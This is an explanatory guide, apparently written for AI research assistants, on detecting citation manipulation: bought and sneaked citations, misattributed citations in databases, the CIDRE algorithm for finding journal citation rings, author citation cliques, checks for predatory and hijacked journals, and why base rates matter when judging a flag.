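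On average, 96% of the five suspicious authors' Google Scholar citations from the peak year were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for the matched authors. One paper cited one of the five 45 times, while no paper cited a matched author more than 15 times. For some of the five, the ten papers that cited them most all listed the same set of their works. Of the 50 citing papers examined, 18 listed the suspicious author's works in their references but mentioned none of them in the main text. About a third of the articles that cited the five were no longer on the servers that had hosted them, although Google Scholar still counted their citations.

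Ibrahim and colleagues measured how concentrated a researcher's citations are with the c²-index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. If 45 papers each cite someone 45 times, those 2,025 citations give a c²-index of 45. Famous researchers can also score high because others often cite many of their works together, so the team multiplied the index by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those n papers. A c²-index of 40 based on 10% of the researcher's citations gives an adjusted value of 4.

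In a database of more than 200 million papers, 485 researchers had an adjusted value of 5 or more. No Nobel laureate exceeded 2, while all four researchers the team examined from public scandals exceeded 5. Four known cases are too few to estimate how often the measure is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that a pioneer could honestly earn a high score. The measure also misses small purchases. The 50 bought citations came from only five papers, so on their own they give a c²-index of at most 5, below the value of about 12 needed to reach the top 1% of researchers.

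A gap between an author's citation counts in Google Scholar and Scopus is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because Google Scholar's coverage is wider and the matched authors had a large gap too. A sudden rise in citations may follow a real discovery, but it is more suspicious when most of the citations come from papers that cite the same long list of one author's works.

A researcher who gains from fake citations may have had nothing to do with them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* (2026) describes rewritten copies of genuine preprints, posted under invented names with unrelated references added. One researcher's conference paper had 91 citations, only four of them from papers published by the two main computing societies. A member of the team that found the copies opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it, and none of them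 did. The cited researcher denied any involvement and said he had reported the fakes himself. Two members of the team pointed out that someone could also plant fake citations to discredit a colleague.

Bought citations are unlikely to disappear soon. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, saw no sign that the service had acted on these findings. *Citation manipulation is on the rise* (2026), from the publishers' association ALPSP, reports that paper mills, which mass-produce papers and sell authorship of them, increasingly offer citation packages too.

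### Identical reference lists on ResearchGate

ResearchGate is a social network where researchers upload papers without peer review. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) began when one of its researchers found themselves falsely listed as an author of a nonsensical article. Searching for its origin led the team to five accounts that appeared to belong to citation sellers. The team collected the 2,988 papers on those accounts and the 12,786 works those papers cited.

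Erdoğan and colleagues looked for papers with identical reference lists instead of measuring one author's citations. Two genuine papers on the same question may share many references but seldom all of them. The team found 240 groups of papers whose lists matched exactly, then checked what share of the cited authors' citations came from these groups. One author had received 22 of 27 ResearchGate citations from them, and another 224 of 436. The share would be much smaller for a well-known researcher whom the fake papers cited only as camouflage.

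For comparison, the team ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers and found 309 groups, most very small. That is about 9 groups per 1,000 papers, compared with 80 per 1,000 on the suspect accounts. The physics figure is probably too high, because that dataset records only citations between papers within it. Two papers that share their only two references inside the dataset would appear identical, even if all their other references differed.

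The main result has a similar problem, because ResearchGate loads its pages in stages and the team captured only about a quarter of the references and citations. Some lists that matched in the captured part may have differed in the rest. It is harder to explain the larger groups this way, since many papers in them cite the same long list. The study also began with suspect accounts, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is across ResearchGate. About 1,000 of the papers seemed to exist to raise citation counts, and the others, including genuine older papers, seemed to be there to make the accounts look respectable.

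### Sneaked references

A sneaked reference appears in the data a publisher registers for a paper but not in the paper itself. It is harder to detect than a bought citation because nothing in the paper looks wrong, and Crossref does not correct the data.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (*Sneaked references*, 2023) discovered the practice through an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Google Scholar showed none of the citations. Most of them supposedly came from three journals of one Indian publisher, but the citing papers did not mention the article.

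The team compared the references on the publisher's website with those in Crossref and in Dimensions, a citation database that uses Crossref's data. One paper listed 7 references on the website. Crossref had 47, the same 7 plus 40 on unrelated subjects. Dimensions had 13 false ones and none of the 7 real ones. Across the three journals, the team counted at least 5,978 sneaked references among 65,836 in Crossref, or 9%. The two researchers who gained the most received 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations.

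These are minimum figures, because the team compared only the lengths of the lists. For the paper above, Dimensions had six more references than the website, although 13 were false. But comparing lengths can also overstate the figure if software misses some references when extracting them from a PDF.

A later study by the same group, *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025), tested two more precise methods on another journal. The first finds the last reference in the PDF and treats everything after it in the Crossref record as sneaked. This works only if the false references come at the end, as they did in this journal. The second searches the full text of the PDF for each registered reference, scores the closest match from 0 to 100, and classes the reference as sneaked if the score is below 60.

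The first method found 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records, and the second found 80,909. Their counts differed for 7% of the comparable papers, mostly by small amounts. Comparing lengths overcounted by 7% overall and was off by 465 references for one paper. The full-text search is the best choice for an assistant because it does not depend on the order of the references, but it works only if the publisher registered the text of each reference, not just its DOI.

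One article in this journal gained 6,059 false citations. OpenAlex showed about 1,800 citations for it, so some of the false data had reached a database that assistants use. The researchers saw no reason to suspect the article's authors, and they could not tell from the data alone whether the publisher had acted on purpose. After reading the publisher's replies, Crossref concluded that the publisher had acted on purpose and began the process of expelling it.

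Nobody knows how common sneaked references are. The researchers compared the number of references in Crossref with the number in the extracted text for 47 million articles, and found noticeably more in Crossref for about 4.2 million. They judged this comparison ineffective, partly because the software had not counted references in supplementary files. Clerical errors also produce false references. A journal of laser dentistry registered 155 references for each article, apparently because someone had pasted each new list over the beginning of an old, longer one.

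### Citations that databases attach to the wrong paper

A much larger error involves no gaming. Many online journals identify an article by a number instead of by its pages. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (Kriváchy, 2025) found that the publisher's data service gave the starting page of every such article as 1 and usually left out the article number. Software that looked for page 1 of a volume found article number 1 and credited it with citations meant for others. In both *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications*, five of the ten most cited articles have the number 1.

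One of these articles, on the black feathers of birds of paradise, had more than 7,000 citations on the journal's website, but 1,323 in Scopus, 584 in Google Scholar and 582 in Web of Science, according to Retraction Watch's *Bug in Springer Nature metadata may be causing ‘significant, systemic’ citation inflation* (2025). Lokman Meho, who studies citation data, checked this article and three others in Scopus and found that fewer than 250 references actually cited each one, so paid databases can also have inflated counts. A Springer Nature spokesperson suspected that incomplete data had made Kriváchy's conclusions misleading, but Crossref later confirmed the basic fault.

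Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* (2026) reports about 150,000 wrong links. Three quarters came from Crossref's own matching and the rest from data supplied by publishers. They are a tiny share of nearly two billion links, but they can badly distort a single article's citation count. Crossref changed its matching method on 29 January 2026, which protects new references, but said it had not yet corrected the old ones.

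Checking which source gives the higher citation count helps to distinguish this error from bought citations. Bought citations tend to make the Google Scholar count much higher than the Scopus count. But for the article on feathers, Google Scholar had less than a tenth of the citations shown on the journal's website.

### Checks from open data

An assistant can start checking the main supplement trial with a few queries to OpenAlex and Crossref. It should request the works that cite the trial, with their authors, dates and places of publication. It can then remove self-citations and see whether many citations arrived at once, or came from one journal or preprint server. It also needs to look for authors whose work is split across more than one record, because this can hide self-citations. The software Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière used split one person into two more often than it merged two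 people into one.

Next, the assistant can compare the trial's citation count in several databases and check whether its article number is 1. If something looks odd, it can check the reference lists of some citing papers in Crossref to see whether they cite many works by the same author or match one another exactly. An empty list isn't evidence either way, since many records lack references. Free tools can do some of this checking for a researcher's whole output. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) presents one that separates citations by the researcher and by co-authors from the rest.

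### Checks that need full text

To confirm that a citation to a blood pressure trial is real, the assistant has to open the citing paper. It should check that the reference list includes the trial, then find the sentence that cites it and judge whether that sentence has anything to do with blood pressure. A reference missing from the paper suggests a sneaked reference or a matching error. A reference that the text never mentions may have been bought or left over from an earlier draft.

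A mismatch in subject between a paper and the work citing it is harder to interpret. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) describes "citation magnets", papers that attract citations from fields where they do not belong, such as computer science papers cited almost only in chemistry. Citations from unrelated fields can also be genuine, such as those to the manual for R, the statistical software. The sentence containing the citation usually shows whether the citing paper uses the cited work.

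Checking ten randomly chosen citing papers is enough to detect a serious problem. If 30% of the citations are false, the chance that all ten are genuine is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If only 10% are false, that chance is 35%, so a clean sample does not rule out a lower rate of false citations. The assistant should include preprints in the sample and note any citing paper it can't open, because leaving these out could remove the papers most likely to be fake.

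The assistant can then give the user a corrected description, for example that 80 of the trial's 300 citations in OpenAlex come from its own authors, and that eight of ten other citing papers discuss the trial in their text. It should not accuse the trial's authors of buying the citations in the other two.

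## Detecting groups of authors or journals that cite one another

Citations to the supplement trial may come from a citation ring even when people other than the trial's authors wrote the citing papers and those papers really discuss the trial. A citation ring is a group of authors or journals that cite one another far more than expected for their subject and size. Each citation may look normal by itself, so the excess is visible only when someone compares the number of citations within the group with the expected number.

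### Why counting links inside a group is not enough

Journals in the same field often cite one another, so software that looks for densely linked clusters of journals mostly finds research fields. In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020) ran three such programs on a network of 48,821 journals. They compared the clusters with 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports, an annual ranking now owned by Clarivate, had suspended for excessive citations between journals. No cluster matched a suspended group, even when they set two of the programs to look for clusters of only a few journals.

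Editors care about this ranking because it gives each journal's impact factor. A journal's 2025 impact factor is the average number of citations its 2023 and 2024 articles received in 2025. In citation stacking, one journal cites another heavily, or several journals cite each other heavily. A few dozen citations to recent papers can double a small journal's impact factor.

### How CIDRE finds a group

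Kojaku and colleagues designed CIDRE, an algorithm that compares the number of citations between each pair of journals with an expected number. It starts from a network of journals in which the weight W of the link from journal i to journal j is the number of citations that papers in i made in one year to papers that j published in the previous two years.

To set the expected number, a statistical model (the degree-corrected stochastic block model) first sorts journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly match research fields. The expected number of citations from i to j is then

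E = (g × r × F) / (G × R)

Here g is the number of citations that i gives and r is the number that j receives. F is the number of citations from i's block to j's block, G is the total that i's block gives, and R is the total that j's block receives. E is therefore higher for large journals and for fields that often cite each other. CIDRE sets E to 1 whenever it would be lower, because otherwise a single citation between distant journals could look excessive.

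A link counts as excessive if it passes two tests. More than half of i's citations to j that year must go to papers from the previous two years, and W must be much larger than E. For the second test, CIDRE assumes that citation counts vary around E as independent random events would (a Poisson distribution). The probability of seeing W or more citations by chance is then

p = 1 − Σ (e^(−E) × E^w / w!), summed over w = 0, 1, …, W − 1

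Because CIDRE tests many links, it uses a standard correction meant to keep false alarms to about 1% of the links it flags.

Each journal in a group then gets two scores:

donor score = excessive citations it gives to the others in the group / all citations it gives

recipient score = excessive citations it receives from the others in the group / all citations it receives

CIDRE begins with all journals in one group and removes each journal whose two scores are both below 0.15. Each removal can lower the scores of the remaining journals, so CIDRE recalculates them and repeats the step until there are no more journals to remove. It then splits the remaining journals into separate groups with no excessive links between them, and reports the groups with at least 50 excessive citations among their members.

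### An example with four journals

Suppose four journals belong to a field whose journals cite only one another and together make 10,000 citations a year to recent papers. Then F, G and R all equal 10,000, so E = g × r / 10,000.

| Link | Citing journal gives (g) | Cited journal receives (r) | Expected (E) | Actual (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 3,000 | 2,500 | 750 | 760 |
| D to C | 2,000 | 2,800 | 560 | 540 |
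| A to B | 200 | 150 | 3 | 60 |
| B to A | 100 | 180 | 1.8 | 4 |

Journals C and D exchange 1,300 citations, about as many as the model predicts for such large journals. Journal A makes only 60 citations to journal B, but that is 20 times the predicted number. If most of those 60 go to recent papers, A's link to B is the only excessive one of the four.

A's donor score is 60/200, or 0.30, and B's recipient score is 60/150, or 0.40. C and D score 0 and drop out, which leaves A and B as a group with 60 excessive citations. If B published 75 articles in the previous two years, its impact factor is 150/75, or 2.0. Without A's citations it would be 1.2.

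### Results against suspended journals

CIDRE found 184 groups in the citation data for 2010 to 2019, averaging four journals each. It detected 12 of the 22 suspended groups, ten of them before Journal Citation Reports did. Kojaku and colleagues counted a suspended group as detected if it shared at least two journals with a CIDRE group and made up at least half of that group. CIDRE missed some of the others because the data was incomplete. In one case, the dataset lacked the two retracted papers that had supplied the citations, and CIDRE found the group once the researchers added them.

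Journal Citation Reports had not suspended 159 of the groups CIDRE detected. In 93 of these, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations inside the group. Some had innocent explanations. One edition of the *Keats-Shelley Journal*'s annual bibliography, with 40 pages of references, supplied all of the journal's citations to seven other literature journals. Articles in two crystallography journals made 594 citations to a paper describing SHELXL, a widely used program that the journals required its users to cite.

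Another group's citations look more like deliberate inflation. In 2019, two surgery journals cited one guideline on writing case reports 483 times. Both required authors to cite it, and its author was an editor of one of them and of the *International Journal of Surgery*, which published the guideline. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) reports that three such guidelines contributed 3.4 points of the *International Journal of Surgery*'s 2022 impact factor of 15.3. A week after this investigation, according to Retraction Watch, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from six journals in the same collection while it re-evaluated them. Clarivate attributed the decision to the quality of the journals' content but gave no details, so the citations may not have been the only reason.

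### Large journals that feed small ones

CIDRE did much worse on later cases. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran CIDRE on open citation data, and it detected none of 15 journal pairs that Clarivate had named for stacking between 2018 and 2023. It missed some pairs because several of the citing journals' publishers had not deposited their reference lists.

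Two pairs with good data revealed a flaw in the pruning step. In one, the large journal *Optik* cited the small *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* many times. The small journal's recipient score was 0.83, but *Optik*'s donor score was only 0.057 because these were a small share of its outgoing citations. CIDRE removed *Optik*, so the small journal's score fell to zero and the group disappeared. The same would happen in the example if C supplied 100 of B's 150 citations. The link would be excessive because the expected number is 45, but C's donor score would be only 100/3,000, or 0.03.

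Lowering the donor threshold did not help, because large journals then linked unrelated groups. At a threshold of 0.01, the largest group had 3,056 journals. Mohasel Arjomandi instead skipped the grouping step and flagged every journal that received at least 50 citations, and at least 15% of all its citations, through excessive links. This flagged 10 of 28 journals suspended for stacking (36%), compared with 7% of journals of similar size that Clarivate had never suspended.

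A simpler rule, which flags a journal if one other journal supplies at least 50 of its citations and at least 15% of the total, found 7 of the 28. The difference was not statistically significant, and an assistant could apply this rule without fitting a model. Either method flags about 3% of the 29,611 journals compared, or roughly 900 to 1,000, of which Clarivate had suspended only about a dozen for stacking. Some of the others may be undetected cases, but a flag is only a reason to look more closely. In a test on Clarivate's next two lists, the method had flagged one of six newly suspended journals in advance, but six journals are too few to show whether it can predict suspensions.

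### Citation cliques among authors

Individual authors can also form rings. In *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026) examined whether such rings are more common among authors who publish in journals with little influence. Using Crossref's records for 2020 to 2024, they had a language model sort the journals into five broad subjects. Within each subject, they ranked journals by Eigenfactor, a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential journals. They then formed 9,431 pairs, each matching an author who published mostly in the bottom quarter with an author from the top quarter who had the same subject and a similar five-year h-index.

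The low-impact authors cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often on average as the other authors did, and their rate of reciprocal citation was 4.7 times as high. Both behaviours were rare. The average rate of citing co-authors was 0.40% for the low-impact authors and 0.06% for the others.

The gap is also a poor guide to how a typical author behaves. Within each subject, a randomly chosen low-impact author was hardly more likely than a randomly chosen high-impact author to have the higher rate of citing co-authors. This suggests that a minority of authors produced much of the gap, whereas Spanakis and colleagues describe a broad shift across authors.

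They then looked for extreme cases by combining a general anomaly detector with a score for how closely an author's citations stayed within a small circle. This flagged 277 authors, 93.5% of them from the low-impact group. The researchers take this percentage as a sign of precision, but they had no confirmed rings to test against. They had also given more weight to the features that best separated low-impact from high-impact authors, so the flagged authors were bound to come mostly from the low-impact group. The paper also gives the same ratios, 6.7 and 4.7, for the flagged authors compared with everyone else. That is implausible for authors selected for being extreme, so those figures may be an error.

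The ten highest-scoring authors had published a median of five papers, often in regional journals on subjects such as Korean soil science. With so few papers, two colleagues who cite each other once can have an extreme score. The largest connected set of flagged authors had 23 members, and those at the edge mostly cited a few in the centre. This may be an organised ring, but a professor and former students could produce the same pattern. Spanakis and colleagues say that their labels do not imply misconduct. Their study is reasonable evidence of a difference between two large groups, but it doesn't show that the method can identify a ring.

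### Detectors that learn from examples

CIDRE uses only citation counts between journals, but a graph neural network can also learn from the papers themselves and from relations between their authors. *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes one such network, GLAD, which evaluates individual citations. It compares the abstracts of the two papers and classifies the apparent purpose of the citing sentence. It also checks whether the authors have worked together, whether the first authors share an institution, and whether the cited author has previously cited the citing author. In principle, this lets it distinguish a relevant citation from a favour between colleagues.

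Reliable examples for training and testing GLAD are hard to find. Liu and colleagues used 4,718 citations connected to eight papers and labelled 300 of them anomalous. Five of the papers were retracted after a stacking scandal. The other three came from groups that CIDRE had flagged, and one of these was the SHELXL paper, which researchers cite to credit software they have used. GLAD was therefore trained, in part, to classify such citations as anomalous.

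Of the citations GLAD flagged, 97% were labeled anomalous (its precision). It found 85% of the anomalous citations, and its accuracy was 91%. These three figures are consistent only if about half of the test citations were anomalous, and they imply that GLAD wrongly flagged about 2.8% of normal citations. If only 1% of 10,000 citations were anomalous, GLAD would correctly flag about 85 of the 100 anomalous ones and wrongly flag about 277 of the 9,900 normal ones, so about three out of four flagged citations would be normal.

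More recent work is also short of known cases. Mohasel Arjomandi describes a 2026 comparison that tested 15 detection methods on only 16 suspended pairs. Until more cases are confirmed, a high score from a learned detector mainly shows that it can reproduce its makers' labels.

### Small fields that cite themselves

Ordinary citation in a small field can look like stacking. In 2018, Clarivate suspended three journals on the history of economic thought for stacking because of one survey article. Of its 212 references, 41 were to recent papers in the *Journal of the History of Economic Thought*. Those 41 citations raised that journal's impact factor from 0.51 to 1.35, according to calculations by Phil Davis in The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing. Davis found no conflicts of interest, and the survey cited its own journal only once.

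Davis contrasts this with a review by the editors of a leading cardiology journal, which cited 261 of that journal's own recent papers. The journal's recent papers received 14,539 citations that year, so the review supplied less than 2% of them and Clarivate took no action. Because Clarivate judges by percentages, journals in a small field can lose their impact factors over a few dozen citations that would hardly matter in a large one. When 17 journals lost their impact factors, Clarivate said it does not presume a motive (Retraction Watch, 2024). An assistant that finds a journal on a suspension list should therefore look up the reason before calling the journal dishonest.

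Larger fields can also be insular. AI safety research mostly aims to keep advanced AI systems under control and avoid catastrophes, while AI ethics focuses on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences. They used keywords to label authors as safety, ethics or mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links connected people with the same label.

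This figure exaggerates the separation, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. Two people who have written only with each other will always have the same label. The gap is smaller when compared with randomly assigned labels. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected, at 15.0%.

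Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations, and they point out that ideas can still pass between researchers who never write together. The two fields' different questions, methods and conferences are enough to explain the separation they found, without any citation gaming. If an assistant finds that only safety researchers support a claim about AI deception, for example, the most likely reason is that few others study the subject.

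### How to tell a ring from a small field

An assistant can start by checking whether the citations are relevant. In an honest specialism, citing and cited papers should cover closely matching subjects. In Mohasel Arjomandi's audit, their titles were less alike in flagged pairs of journals than in comparable pairs. The citing papers in flagged pairs also cited the other journal about twice each, compared with 1.3 times in the comparison pairs. But relevance can mislead in both directions. Citations to software such as SHELXL are genuine even though the subjects differ, and a surgeon who follows a guideline has a reason to cite it even if the editor demanded the citation to raise an impact factor.

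Timing is suspicious when nearly all the citations go to papers from the two years that count towards the impact factor. Of *Optik*'s citations to the Ukrainian journal, 99.5% went to such papers. The survey in the history of economics also cited only recent papers, though, because its purpose was to review two years of work. Citations in a young field can show the same pattern because almost every paper is recent.

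Reciprocal citation is an even less reliable sign of manipulation. Doctors at the few hospitals that treat a rare disease will naturally cite each other, and the citations in a stacking scheme may all go one way, from a large journal to a small one. Reciprocity is more suspicious when the authors work on unrelated subjects or the exchange begins suddenly.

The most useful check is whether anyone outside the group has tested the claim, because it helps show whether the claim is true, not only why people cited it. A successful outside test supports the claim even if the group also inflated its citations. But the lack of an outside test does not show that the group is a citation ring, since outsiders may not have the patients, equipment or interest.

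For the supplement trial, an assistant can group the citing papers by author and search for trials by other teams. It might then tell the user that four researchers who often write together produced 60 of the 80 citing papers, and that no other team has repeated the trial. The assistant does not need to decide whether the four form a citation ring, because more citations from them would add little evidence for the trial's result either way.

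## Judging journals, conferences, preprint servers and company reports

Even if researchers outside the group cite the supplement trial, it may have been published without review. An assistant can use the venue, meaning the journal, conference, server or website that published the trial, to judge whether it was probably reviewed. The venue is weaker evidence about the result. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026), which describes a tool for assessing journals, acknowledges that legitimate journals publish some poor research and predatory journals occasionally publish valid work.

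### Lists of suspect and approved journals

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent fabricated papers with serious errors to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish. *Predatory publishing lists* (Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 journals accepted their submission and 98 rejected it. About 60% of these 255 submissions showed no sign of peer review.

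Lists of suspect journals try to warn people about such venues. The librarian Jeffrey Beall started the best-known one in 2008 and took it down in 2017, though other people maintain copies. Looking up a journal takes seconds, and a match usually means that a person once examined it. But Kakamad and colleagues compared ten lists and found that only four state their criteria and only one clearly explains how a journal can get off the list. Four name Beall's List as their main source, so matches on several lists may go back to one librarian's decision. (Some of the review's authors belong to Kscien, a research organisation from Iraq's Kurdistan region that runs one of the ten lists.)

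The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an approved list, holds more than 22,000 journals and removes those that break its rules, for example by giving no information about their editors. A listing therefore shows that someone has examined the journal's stated practices, but not that each paper is reliable. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* found that the largest publishers, such as Springer Nature and Elsevier, had the most cancer papers resembling retracted paper-mill work, although these made up only about 10% of their output.

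Lists of suspect journals and lists of approved journals sometimes contradict each other. *Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) compares two suspect lists with two approved ones and finds 72 journals on both sides. Part of the problem is that the definition of a predatory journal includes a motive, which a list's compilers have to guess, as well as signs they can observe. In 2019, 43 experts agreed that predatory journals put self-interest ahead of scholarship and show signs such as false information, a lack of transparency or aggressive solicitation.

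### Publication records and trained classifiers

If a journal isn't on any list, an assistant can look at its publication record. Florath's tool treats more than 1,000 papers a year as a possible sign of mass production, and fewer than 0.5 citations per paper as a sign of low impact. It also checks whether the journal's Crossref records include abstracts, references and funding details. These data are free and cover journals that no expert has examined. However, some large, legitimate journals publish thousands of papers a year, and new journals haven't had time to collect citations. The right threshold also depends on the field, as it does for self-citation.

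A classifier learns such signs from examples. Šamárek and Martinek describe one trained on the websites of 833 suspect and 1,213 approved journals. On journals like those in its training set, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many suspect journals it finds with how many of its flags are correct. That score did not predict how it would do on other journals. When other researchers tried it on the 50 journals that the *Financial Times* uses to rank business schools, it flagged 88% of them as suspect.

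Zhuang, Liang and Acuña (2025) built a more transparent classifier in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals*. They trained it on 12,869 journals in DOAJ and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices, using the journals' websites and patterns such as authors' h-indices and self-citation. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* reports that the classifier flagged 1,437 of 15,191 other journals, 1,092 correctly and 345 wrongly. It missed about 1,780 questionable journals.

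Reports of this work give a "false positive rate" of about 24%. In statistics, this term normally means the share of sound journals that a test wrongly flags. Here it means the share of flagged journals that were sound, as Acuña explains to Beadle in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*. The counts agree, since 345 of the 1,437 flagged journals were sound, which is 24%. The classifier wrongly flagged roughly 3% of the 12,300 or so sound journals.

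The counts also imply that the classifier found only 38% of the questionable journals (1,092 of 2,872), so a journal that it passes may still be questionable. All these figures are estimates because experts reviewed only a subset of the flagged journals, according to CU Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1000 questionable scientific journals* (2025). Acuña also has a commercial interest in such tools because he founded a company that sells research-integrity software, as The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* discloses.

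### How Aletheia-Probe combines the evidence

Florath's open-source tool, Aletheia-Probe, gathers these kinds of evidence for one journal or a whole bibliography. The version used in a later study of arXiv had 22 sources. Nine are suspect lists, eight are approved lists or indexes, and three analyse publication records. The other two, a list of hijacked journals and a database of retractions, appear in the results but do not affect the verdict.

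The tool looks up the venue by name and, where possible, by ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical. Each source that finds the venue returns a vote with a confidence between 0 and 1. The tool multiplies each confidence by the source's weight (equal for all sources in the arXiv study) and totals the votes for and against the venue. It calls the venue predatory only if at least one suspect list matches and the total against is larger. It calls the venue "suspicious" if only the publication record looks bad, and "unknown" if no source gives a confident match.

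Suppose one suspect list matches a journal with confidence 0.9, while two indexes support the journal with 0.7 and 0.5. The totals are 0.9 against and 1.2 in favour, so the journal passes. Without the second index, it would count as predatory. A verdict can depend on which databases the tool includes, and the sum treats sources as independent even when one has copied from another. Being in an index also shows only that readers can find a journal, not that it has good editors.

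The tool prints what each source found, and these findings are more useful to an assistant than its overall verdict. A user can do more with "one national list names this journal, but Scopus and six other sources accept it" than with the word "legitimate".

### Suspect journals in arXiv reference lists

In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) ran the tool on the reference files of 167,727 papers submitted to arXiv in 2025. These files often contain thousands of unused references, so Florath kept only the 8.7 million entries that the papers appeared to cite. Of these, 5,911 (0.068%) matched at least one suspect list. Among the 4.3 million entries that the tool confidently matched in any source, it classified 2,197 (0.051%) as predatory. About 1.15% of the papers cited at least one of them.

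Florath then removed each list's own vote in turn and checked how often the remaining sources still gave a predatory verdict.

| Suspect list | Cited entries that match | Still predatory without this list's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kscien, publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| predatoryjournals.org | 121 | 94.2% |
| Beall's List | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| Kscien, single journals | 2,202 | 61.9% |
| Algerian national list | 4,125 | 19.8% |
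| Kscien, conferences | 53 | 0% |

Two small Indian lists had 2.2% and 0% support, and a third list also had none. These percentages measure agreement between lists, which may agree because they share a source. Kscien drew on Beall's List, so the strong support for its list of publishers partly counts the same judgement twice. Low support is just as ambiguous, because a list that included bad journals before any other list did would also have low support.

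Only one of the nine lists targets conferences, which helps explain why 0.007% of cited conference papers matched a list, compared with 0.100% of journal articles. An assistant learns more about a conference by checking who reviews its papers and whether it appears in an established ranking such as CORE than by finding no match on a suspect list.

Journal names caused a larger problem. The tool initially labelled 2,723 references predatory. Half of these gave an ISSN, so Florath could check whether the cited journal was the one behind the suspect vote. In 534 cases it was not. That is 19.6% of all the labelled references and 39.4% of those with an ISSN. Most of these mismatches are inferred, because the suspect record had no ISSN of its own. After correcting the errors, Florath could fully verify the journal's identity for only 33 of the remaining 2,197 references.

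A single title can cause a large error. The Algerian list names a *Journal of Scientific Computing*, apparently meaning a fake website that used the name of a genuine Springer journal. All 1,719 references that matched this entry cited the genuine journal. They don't affect the 0.051% figure, because other sources outweighed the list, but the 0.068% figure includes them and would be 0.048% without them.

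Other errors lower the figures. The tool could not identify the venue of 26% of the cited entries, and if only one in 1,000 of those were predatory, the count of 2,197 would double. Florath also tested the tool on journals that DOAJ had removed but that are on no suspect list, and it classified 67.4% of them as legitimate. The study covers mostly computer science, physics and mathematics, so it is weak evidence of how often papers on food supplements cite predatory journals.

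### Hijacked journals

The fake *Journal of Scientific Computing* is a hijacked journal, a copy that uses a real journal's name and often its ISSN to collect fees from authors. Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two methods. Fraudsters may build a fake website for a journal, preferring journals that exist only in print or in a local language because the fake is then easier to find than the original. Or they may register a journal's expired web address. The *Russian Law Journal* lost its address this way, and the new owner published hundreds of papers from various disciplines under its name.

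The list of hijacked journals that Abalkina maintains with Retraction Watch has more than 400 entries and grows by 70 to 80 a year. Hijacked journals are less common than predatory ones, but lists of approved journals offer little protection against them because they use the names of real journals. Abalkina found 67 that had got into Scopus since 2013. Some had their papers indexed there, some had replaced the real journal's web link, and 11 had done both. Abalkina also told Retraction Watch about a study in which 66% of sampled papers from hijacked journals contained plagiarism.

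To detect a hijacked journal, an assistant should compare the paper's web address with the real journal's, and check whether the paper's exact site address is on Abalkina's list. Some hijacked journals use fake DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20 instead of 10. Others register real DOIs, so the assistant should also confirm the publisher in Crossref and on the ISSN Portal. A matching ISSN is weak evidence by itself, because hijackers copy it. Other warning signs are papers far from the journal's subject and a web address that was registered recently and anonymously.

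### What a flag means when bad references are rare

When bad references are rare, most flags are false alarms, as in the example with the citation detector GLAD. Florath's figure of 0.068% means 68 matching references in every 100,000. Suppose 70 in 100,000 are bad, and a test flags 95% of bad references (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of sound ones (its specificity). It will flag about 67 bad references (0.95 × 70) and about 999 sound ones (0.01 × 99,930), so only about 6% of its 1,066 flags will be correct.

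The same invented test does much better where bad references are common:

| Bad references per 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 67 | 999 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

An assistant checking the bibliography of a physics paper is probably near the first row, while one following links from a supplement seller's website may be nearer the last. The base rate matters more here than small improvements to the test, so an assistant should estimate it for the papers it is checking before reporting a flag.

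A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. An equally accurate second test of the 1,066 flagged references would flag about 63 bad ones and 10 sound ones, so 86% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a second list copied from the first would repeat all 999 false alarms. Opening the journal's website and checking its ISSN is a better second test than consulting another list.

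Finding out what the test missed is harder. Florath calculates that someone would have to review about 5,880 random references without finding a bad one to show that the rate of undetected bad references is no higher than 0.051%.

### Preprint servers

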